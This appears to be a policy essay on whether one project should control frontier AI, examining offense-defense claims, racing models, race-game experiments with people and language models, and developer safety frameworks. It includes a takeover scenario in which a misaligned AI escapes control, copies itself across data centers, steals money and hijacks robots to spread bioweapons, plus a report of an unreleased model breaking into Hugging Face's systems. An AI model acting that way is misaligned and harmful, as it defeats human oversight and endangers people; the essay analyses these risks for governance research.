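# Arguments for centralizing control over AI that do not need attack to beat defense

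## What centralizing control over AI means and why people propose it

Centralizing AI development means allowing only one project to train the most capable AI models. Companies in the United States and China now compete to build those models, and some researchers and government advisers have proposed replacing them with a single body. The familiar security argument is that if AI makes attacking much easier than defending, a world with many builders of powerful AI will not stay safe for long.

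But the same people also give reasons that don't involve attack. For example, they worry that competing companies will skimp on safety, or that nobody will be able to slow down when it matters. Those reasons could hold even if defense keeps up with attack, so whether they do is a separate question from the security one.

### What counts as centralization

The definition comes from Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) they ask whether it would be good to have one project where there are now several. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do all the economically useful work that people do.) They call development centralized when just one project does pre-training, as they explain in the discussion below the forum version,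 *Should there be just one western AGI project?*

Pre-training is the first long stage of building a model. The developer feeds huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts that data well. This can take months on a very large number of specialized chips, and it gives the model much of its general ability. Developers then train the model further for particular uses, such as chatting or writing code.

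Centralizing pre-training in a single project could still leave a good deal of competition in place. Hadshar and Davidson sketch a version in which the project does only pre-training and safety testing, and private companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them.

Governments could create a single project by merging the existing ones or by shutting down all but the leader. Hadshar and Davidson think both routes would need heavy US government involvement. Rules that bind several developers do not count as centralization, even if each developer needs permission before a large training run. A critic in the forum discussion objects that rules this strict amount to centralization, but they would still leave the technology with several developers rather than a single project.

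A single project would replace the frontier developers, the organizations that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. One fear is that they will build misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misuse is a different problem, in which a person tells the AI to do harm and it complies.

### Who trains frontier models in December 2026

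A generous count gives about ten frontier AI developers, six in the United States and four in China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the capabilities of AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China. Amazon arguably became the sixth US developer on December 1, when it published its Ergo model.

A stricter reading gives a shorter list. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights private. Epoch AI's scores from the spring of 2026 fit that number. The best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another on its capability index, while the best Chinese model, from Moonshot, was about eight points below the top. Moonshot has since moved up. *Kimi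 K3.1 Pro*, a page by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, ranks the company's October release fourth among more than 200 models, so a count of four developers is probably too low now.

Few organizations can afford to train the most advanced AI systems. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. He thinks another increase of that size is possible by 2030, at a cumulative cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Universities and start-ups cannot raise that much, so governments have only some five to ten very large companies to deal with.

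Some developers publish their models' weights, so far more people can use a model of nearly this quality than can train one. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far they lag by looking up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

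These numbers may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months on private tests, which are harder for developers to train for. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Even on the longer estimates, a capability that only the leading company sells today will probably be widely available within a year.

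### The forms a single project could take

The best-known proposal is a national project modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret US program that built the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described it in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He offers it first as a prediction, but also calls it "the only sane one" of the options. He expects frightening demonstrations of AI's abilities to lead the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028. The leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government, under an arrangement similar to defense contracting. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Private companies could pursue civilian uses once the worst danger had passed. The United States would also lead a nonproliferation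 regime for the rest of the world and enforce it if necessary.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program of this kind. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue against it. They expect a secret, military project to erode public trust in AI and provoke a race with China, and they would rather copy the Apollo program, which was public and civilian. Their version would fund research and spread AI through the economy without making anyone the sole builder, so it would not centralize control over AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

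A national project would be the only AI project in the United States, but the four Chinese developers would continue their work. That is why Hadshar and Davidson write about one *western* project, and why much of their analysis concerns how China would respond.

An international project could cover more of the field. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments fund and run together. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar instead propose Intelsat, which governments founded in the 1960s to own a global system of communications satellites. They prefer it because it was a commercial venture, and they expect people to use AGI mostly for commercial purposes.

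MacAskill gives a detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands and Japan. All members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, would require a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. Countries that stay out but stop training frontier models would get cheap access and a share of the equity. Countries that keep training would lose AI-related trade with the members. It is unclear whether that would be enough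 to bring in China, and MacAskill supports the scheme only tentatively.

Belfield proposes reaching something similar more gradually, through a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. The partnership would start with a pilot and bring in the remaining projects later.

The single project could also be a favored company. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy. In the one-company version, governments would help a chosen firm gain a big lead through subsidies, tax breaks and regulation that hampers its competitors, for instance by restricting their access to advanced chips. The firm could also buy those competitors, and the US government could agree not to enforce antitrust law against it. Strictly speaking, this becomes centralization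 only once every competitor has been bought or has dropped out, since the design does not forbid others to train AI. Bostrom does not take a side between this version and one with several companies, which he considers close to the present situation.

The US government has become more involved in the AI industry without merging its companies. In June 2026, Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reported that President Trump was looking into government stakes in American AI companies, which would leave the companies separate. In October, Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot forbid anyone to train a model.

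### The security argument

The familiar case for a single project has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will let many actors do irreversible harm.
2. Attack beats defense: doing such harm costs much less than preventing or containing it.
3. So prevention requires control over who builds the most capable AI.
4. Such control requires a single holder.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, to produce new weapons and new ways of hacking, and he expects private companies to lose it to "dozens of rogue states". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which makes the security case at length, says Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all of these companies already.

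The premise that attack beats defense is often unstated. Aschenbrenner hopes that the United States can use superintelligence to harden its infrastructure and to "stabilize the offense/defense balance" in biology, which suggests he expects the balance to favor attack until someone does. The critic in the forum discussion states the premise directly, writing that if one side tried to destroy humanity and another with similar resources tried to protect it, the destroyers would win. The critic's reasons are that people die easily and will give in to threats against their families, and that technologies such as engineered pandemics favor attack. The critic calls these reasons intuitions, which is largely accurate.

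If nobody can stop an attack once the attacker has the means, the only option is to intervene earlier, while someone is building them. That looks feasible because so few companies can train frontier models. The argument that a single holder should have this control is weaker. Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons, which the United States does not keep in check by giving several companies their own arsenals. He also thinks regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. Hadshar and Davidson reply that they see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, though they admit they are not experts on this.

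The argument changes if attack does not beat defense and defenders with similar resources can prevent or contain most AI-enabled attacks. Some people will still get hold of dangerous AI and use it, but others can patch the software or shut down the rogue system before the harm becomes irreversible. Keeping the most capable AI from everyone who might misuse it is then useful but not essential, so the third premise does not follow and the fourth loses its support. Hadshar and Davidson make the same connection when they discuss theft, arguing that the more AI favors attack, the more it matters that nobody steals the weights.

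The other arguments for a single project are not about attackers. Aschenbrenner fears that commercial competition could push all the companies to race through the most dangerous period. MacAskill wants a monopoly largely for the breathing space it would give. The forum critic sees each additional project as another chance to build a misaligned AI. Any one developer can release a model that all the others consider too dangerous, and rivals may find it hard to agree on a slower pace. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay about the dangers of concentrated power, concedes that decentralized development may make it harder to coordinate on safety. A merged project could also pool chips and scientists.

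None of these reasons is stated in terms of attack, but some may still depend on whether attack beats defense. For example, one misaligned AI among many systems causes a catastrophe only if the other systems and the institutions around them fail to stop it in time, which depends on the balance between attack and defense.

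## What "offense has the advantage" means, and how to tell which arguments rely on it

People who say that AI gives attackers the advantage can mean at least four different things:

1. People who attack with the help of AI will beat people who defend with it.
2. One state will be able to use AI to disarm another.
3. One misaligned AI could beat the rest of civilization, including all the other AI systems.
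4. AI could cause a catastrophe by accident, with no attacker at all.

The last claim isn't strictly about attack, but it usually comes up in the same discussions because one careless developer could also harm everyone else by accident. An argument for a single project may need only one of these claims. Showing that terrorists would fail, for example, doesn't answer the worry about a misaligned AI.

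### An example of each claim

Terrorism is the usual example of human attackers winning. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, although its members had limited expertise. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a national security policy proposal, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a similar group to do far more damage with AI that can guide it through designing a virus, finding the materials to make it and spreading it. A virus also keeps copying itself while doctors look for a treatment.

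Disarming a state is a different problem, because a country with nuclear weapons can deter an attack as long as some of them would survive it. Submarines help with this because they are hard to find. As Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), American war plans leaned much more toward striking first until the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had weapons that were reasonably safe from a surprise attack. AI that could track submarines and mobile missile launchers would remove that safety. Hendrycks and colleagues list both kinds of tracking, along with a missile shield that would stop an enemy from hitting back. The shield would be a defensive weapon, but it would make attacking safer, so progress in defensive technology does not always help the side under attack.

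The story offered for the claim about a misaligned AI begins with a system that escapes human control and copies itself to many data centers. The system steals money online, as North Korea's hackers do, and breaks into the robots that companies are now developing for homes and factories. The robots then spread biological weapons, and the survivors are too weak to respond. The story leaves out the hardest part of the claim because it includes no other AI systems that guard the networks or design vaccines.

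Accidents can happen without a hostile person or machine. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. They had assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would react, but both did. The force was 15 million tons, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom points out that the scientists' predecessors had calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that we are lucky they got that calculation right.

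### Why one claim can hold while another fails

Even the claim about human attackers can be true in one field and false in another. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser such as Chrome, the developer can send users a fix, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software can hold up well against attacks. Nobody can update the human body that way, so protecting people from a virus means developing, testing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine or drug, and many viruses still have no cure.

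Some computer systems, like the human body, are much harder to patch than a browser. Power and water companies often leave known flaws open for years because they can't interrupt service or because the firm that wrote the software has gone out of business. An AI that finds flaws easily could therefore make browsers safer while making waterworks more vulnerable to attack.

Offense can also have the advantage for terrorists but not between states, or the reverse. An engineered virus might be a terrible weapon in the hands of a small group, but it would not stop a nuclear power's submarines from retaliating. A method for tracking submarines would greatly interest another nuclear power but hardly interest a terrorist group.

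Human attackers are harder to separate from a misaligned AI, since the AI could use any weapon that people can. If engineered viruses beat every defense, the AI could use them to do enormous harm. It might still not win, because an AI that needs people to run power stations and make chips would lose by killing them. The robots in the story above matter so much because they could do that work instead.

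Defenders could also hold off every human attacker and still lose to a misaligned AI, which might be far more capable than any other system. The other systems might also share its flaw and help it, or do nothing.

### Why there is no single balance to measure

The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the idea of an offense-defense balance in 1978 to explain when states are likely to fight. An old rule of thumb for ground war is that the invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender, but many people believe that the attacker has the advantage in cyberspace.

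Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that anyone can usefully define a single balance, even for cyberspace. The phrase can refer to how likely an attack is, how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how far one side can coerce the other, or even inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. These measures can conflict. For example, cheap hacking tools might give a small country new leverage over a large one while making serious attacks less likely, because the two sides have a milder way to fight. Even spending is hard to measure. An earlier study that Lohn took part in found estimates of the cost of an offensive operation that differed by a factor of a million.

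Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. For example, attackers need only one success, but they have to get through every layer of protection. They choose when to strike, while defenders design the network and can watch what happens on it. He then added 48 claims by other scholars about the nature of cyber conflict and asked how better AI would affect each. This gave 44 likely effects, some good for attackers and some for defenders. Lohn calls these judgments preliminary, but even a rough list shows that a single verdict on which side AI favors would not be very informative. A bank with round-the-clock security staff and a small firm with none will not benefit equally from the same AI.

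He thinks it is more useful to ask how AI will shift the balance, and how to push it toward defense, than to ask who is ahead. The same applies to the debate about centralization, where general claims that AI favors attack or defense are too vague to justify putting one project in charge or to refute the idea. Comparing the resources needed to cause a harm with those needed to prevent or contain it makes sense only for a particular harm and a particular pair of opponents.

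### Where people state the premise openly

Hendrycks and colleagues say more clearly than most that AI often favors attack, particularly in biology and against critical infrastructure. They propose that governments let a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses spread widely if it favors defense, and restrict it if it favors attack and could cause a catastrophe. For AI, this means tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights, and getting AI companies to block dangerous requests, to keep terrorists and small hostile states from getting AI that can design weapons of mass destruction.

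They nevertheless reject a single project, because an American one would probably sit in a desert compound that satellites could easily see, and China would not wait passively for it to succeed. Their alternative is a standoff in which each great power threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, for instance by hacking its training runs or, at worst, bombing its data centers.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that attack often beats defense, but draw the opposite conclusion about monopoly. Their standoff depends on attack being easy, at least against data centers. If defenders could protect data centers well, a single project would be less needed to protect against terrorists, but it would also be harder for anyone to stop.

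A forum post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, does use offense's advantage to argue for a monopoly. It follows the security argument already described, but adds that training advanced AI gets cheaper every year, so more people will be able to use it to design extremely destructive weapons. It also adds that threats of retaliation work between two or three powers but not among many. The post concludes that a central authority stronger than everyone else has to keep the technology from spreading.

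The argument depends mostly on the premise that nobody will be able to defend against all of these weapons. The post concedes that defense may win in some fields, such as cryptography, but argues that it would have to win in all of them, because a single cheap weapon could destroy everything. It also argues that attackers can always spend less, for example by releasing two viruses at once or putting a nuclear bomb in a shipping container instead of on a missile. These are good examples, but they don't establish the general claim that the cost of defense grows exponentially while the cost of attack grows linearly.

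A commenter below the post argues that a small group may be able to *harm* the strongest powers but will never *defeat* them, because bioweapons work slowly and drones can stop other drones. The commenter even welcomes the ability to do harm, arguing that democracy followed when peasants could shoot knights and the powerful had to take them seriously. This distinction is useful, but it is only of limited reassurance here, because a virus that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe even if every army survived it.

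The post has two other weaknesses as an argument for centralization. First, it predicts that the United States and China will nationalize their leading AI companies and then control the technology together. That may well be a frightening amount of power, but there would still be two projects rather than one. Second, its list of unstoppable weapons groups together two different problems, mirror life and misaligned superintelligence. Mirror life, meaning bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that our immune systems might not recognize, is something a terrorist might use, while misaligned superintelligence might come from a developer who meant no harm. Better vaccines or a treaty against biological weapons would not settle whether anyone could contain such a superintelligence.

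Another post, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), makes the same argument more briefly. It argues that a world in which many people can use AI to invent weapons and build still better AI is unlikely to stay stable. The post estimates the risk of a very bad outcome under concentrated power at 1 to 10 percent and says concentration may be the least bad practical option. That comparison depends on the premise that a world with widely shared AI would be unstable.

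### Dangers that need no attacker

Bostrom gives the most general version of the worry. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If technology keeps advancing, civilization will then almost certainly suffer devastation unless it changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

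The qualification about government is important because states today can't reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably stop states from acting against the common interest. People also want many different things, and a few want destruction for its own sake. Bostrom calls this combination the semi-anarchic default condition. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

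He describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball, each with a made-up or exaggerated example:

- **Easy nukes (Type 1).** Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but with billions of people that is enough.
- **Safe first strike (Type 2a).** Only a few states have the weapons, but whoever attacks first wins, so each has a strong reason not to wait.
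- **Worse global warming (Type 2b).** The same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Each person does very little damage, and together they ruin the world.
- **Surprising strangelets (Type 0).** A physics experiment unexpectedly starts a process that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

Easy nukes correspond to the claim about human attackers, and a safe first strike to the claim about one state disarming another. How bad easy nukes are depends on how much effort an attack takes and how much damage it does. If five moderately skilled people need a year to make one small bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same five people could make a virus that kills billions, civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

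Global warming and the physics experiment involve no attacker, so stronger defense against attackers would not prevent either one. A single project would not necessarily prevent them either. For warming, Bostrom wants an institution that can make every state do its part, which would regulate many emitters rather than give one a monopoly on emitting. AI could do damage in a similar way. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that companies and armies will gradually hand more decisions to AI to avoid falling behind, until people can no longer take back control. A single project that sold its AI to all of them could produce the same result.

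The physics experiment is an even weaker case for merging developers. Bostrom's definition covers only accidents in which the people responsible would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated perfectly, because they misjudged the risk. A merged project could make the same mistake unless it were more careful than the developers it replaced, and merging doesn't guarantee that.

Rivalry plays a part in most of the accidents people fear from AI. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to be sure. They would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler might not. If they had tested the bomb and ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have intended the disaster, but competition would have helped cause it. Bostrom therefore groups this case with the safe first strike, as a situation in which powerful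 actors have a reason to take a terrible risk. He suggests that a race to superintelligence could be a real example, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

That case matters most for centralization, because merging the rivals would remove their reason to hurry. But it still matters whether the other rivals could shut down an unsafe AI after it is launched.

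The economist Robin Hanson is skeptical of this approach. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computers. He also warns that unlikely but extreme scenarios make a poor basis for policy, much as hard cases make bad law. Past trends are weak evidence about a weapon that nobody has invented, so the missing data do not refute Bostrom. Hanson's objection is stronger against anyone who wants to act on the hypothesis now by giving one body enormous power, because the dangers of doing that are less hypothetical.

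### How to test the other arguments

One way to tell whether an argument for centralization relies on offense having the advantage is to check how much of it still holds in a defense-favoring world, where defenders can contain most AI-enabled attacks and no major power can disarm another. Whether the real world will be like this is a separate question.

An argument *stands* if it is about as strong in the defense-favoring world as it was before. It *weakens* if it still gives some reason for a single project, but less than before, and it *falls* if it gives none. For instance, the fear that terrorists will steal a model's weights weakens, since theft matters less when defense is strong. The complaint that several developers waste money by duplicating each other's work stands, since it doesn't involve attackers.

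The test leaves open whether one misaligned AI could beat everyone else. Any argument that more developers means more chances of a misaligned AI would succeed almost automatically if we assumed that it could, and fail almost automatically if we assumed that it couldn't. So we also need to check whether each argument relies on an unstated assumption that nobody could contain the AI.

Alignment is still unsolved in the defense-favoring world. Developers can't be sure that their most capable systems have the goals they intended, and their tests may miss a dangerous system. They also make ordinary mistakes, and nothing stops them from racing each other. Some attacks still get past the defenses and kill people.

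Finally, defenders in this world can usually hold off terrorists, criminals and rival states of about their own strength, but they may not be able to hold off a single project that has the most capable AI and decides to use it against everyone else.

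## Competition between developers and the erosion of safety

People who worry that competing companies will skimp on safety have in mind a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts its safety effort because its rivals might. Spelled out, the argument for replacing the rivals with a single project goes like this:

1. Safety work slows a developer down, because it takes time, staff and chips that could have gone into making the model more capable.
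2. The developer that gets there first gains a lot, and the others lose out.
3. If the winner's AI causes a catastrophe, the losers suffer too, so a developer can't protect itself by being careful and coming second.
4. Developers can't reliably bind each other to be careful.
5. So each developer takes risks that it would not take if it had no rivals.
6. A single project has no rivals, so it would not take those risks.

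None of these premises involves an attacker. Most are plausible for frontier AI, although people disagree about how valuable it is to be first and whether rivals could enforce an agreement. The final step of the argument is less obvious than it seems.

### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) puts the argument into mathematical form. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.

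The winner's AI then either works or causes a disaster. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, not the losers'. It equals one minus that level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of ruining everyone.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is enmity. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

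Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team leads the next by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the second team could win by setting its own safety just below 0.8. That would give it an almost 80 percent chance of a success worth 1, which is better than the 0.5 it would get by letting the leader win. So the leader has to accept some risk to stay ahead.

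The leader can increase its safety only up to the point where the second team would gain by overtaking it. Call the leader's safety level s and its capability lead Δ. To overtake, the second team must lower its own safety to s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it holds back, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s, where e is enmity. It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no larger than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its capability lead divided by enmity, or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

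In the example this is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. The second team could still win by going down to 0.2, but its expected payoff would be the same as from staying behind (half of 0.4), so it stays behind.

Both teams lose from this. If they could guarantee complete safety, the leader's expected payoff would be 1 instead of 0.4, and the second team's would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. They end up with a 60 percent risk of disaster, though neither is reckless by temperament.

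### More teams and more information

Adding teams erodes safety further because it brings the second team closer to the first. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability falls at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five.

The size of µ matters too. When it is small, teams differ little in skill and can gain a lot by skipping precautions. When it is large, skill mostly decides the race. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

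| Number of teams | Small skill differences (µ = 0.5), capabilities unknown | Small skill differences, capabilities public | Large skill differences (µ = 2), capabilities unknown | Large skill differences, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 60% | 65% |

The risk is higher in every row when capabilities are public. This surprised Armstrong and colleagues, since we usually expect informed people to make better decisions. "Unknown" means that a team doesn't know even its own capability. If such a team cuts its safety by a small amount, it raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it also adds risk in the one case out of n in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(e × n). With public information, a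 leader that sees a rival right behind it has to cut its safety much further.

Teams are still safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. But if µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, adding teams can even reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

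Frontier AI looks more like the case with public information. Companies publish test results and outsiders rank the models, so everyone can see how close the leaders are. Hiding the results would not clearly help, since, as Armstrong and colleagues note, secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other.

### What the model supports besides merging

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but their formulas suggest that a partial merger may not achieve much. When teams differ little in skill and information is public, going from ten teams to five lowers the risk from 91 to 83 percent. The risk falls most when only one team remains, because a team with no rivals chooses complete safety.

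That last result follows from the model's assumption that speed is useful only for beating a rival, which means a lone team gives up nothing by being careful. A real single project would still have reasons to hurry, including a budget, a deadline and probably a president who wants results before the next election.

In the model, a rule that binds every team has the same effect as a merger. If a regulator could force every team to choose complete safety, the most capable team would win and the risk would be zero. Enforcing such a rule is hard, but the model also leaves out the difficulties of running a single project.

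Another option is to make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner has to give away 60 percent, and all the developers value those causes as much as their own profits, the loser misses out on much less. Effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the leader in the example above can choose complete safety.

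Bova and colleagues find that developers often gain from joining such a scheme, especially when the race is very dangerous. They suggest that it take effect only once every developer has signed, so none has to commit first. Its weak point is enforcement, because a company that had just built the most powerful AI might be able to ignore its promise.

### Experiments with people and language models

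The model assumes that developers calculate their best strategy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave. They paid online participants to play a game in pairs, with each person acting as a company, and 340 people finished it.

In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Choosing Unsafe earned a player 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

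However, a winner could lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of this rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version. For instance, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time in the 60 percent version had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Players who came second didn't face this risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Its results differed from those of the other two, but the researchers describe the direction of the difference inconsistently.

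They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. In one of their simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Even this result is not completely solid, because the link narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of regression they had originally planned.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often, but the regressions support this mainly for rounds that followed a Safe choice by both players. Even in those rounds, the result is significant only if the regression includes each player's first-round choice (p = 0.048 with it, p = 0.11 without it). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the relationship seems to disappear or reverse. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations found after the fact.

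Every participant had a rival, which is a larger problem for the debate about centralization. Without a group that played alone, we can't tell how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the extra points for Unsafe. The game also leaves out harm to anyone except the winner, and that harm is most of what people worry about with AI. So the game offers some support for the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but it doesn't test whether a single project would be more careful.

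Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and found large differences between them. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average of 56 percent, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

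They also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using the two small OpenAI models. Adding competitors did not consistently raise the Unsafe rate. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16 percent of decisions with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent throughout. GPT-5-nano did choose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading or tied for the lead (20 percent), but for GPT-5.4-nano the difference was only about three points.

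These results are weak evidence against the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of companies. It also isn't clear that the models were really playing the game. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model's understanding, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. In other tests, telling a model that its company's executive loved risk rather than avoided it raised the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, a much bigger effect than any the researchers found for competition. This mostly shows that language models do what their instructions suggest.

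### What developers have written about their rivals

Some AI companies have written down how their rivals' behavior could affect their own safety measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers AI abilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under its second version, from April 2025, OpenAI could lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a dangerously capable system in that area without comparable safeguards.

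To use the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that lowering its safeguards didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when the company published it.

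The conditions would prevent the worst kind of spiral, because two companies that both followed this clause would each have to stay above the other's level and so could not keep undercutting each other. But a third company without such a policy could still pull both down close to its own standard.

This wording may change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, may have reached the framework's highest danger level for hacking.

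Anthropic has gone further in making its plans depend on others. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

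Anthropic's reasoning is close to the argument at the start of this section. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

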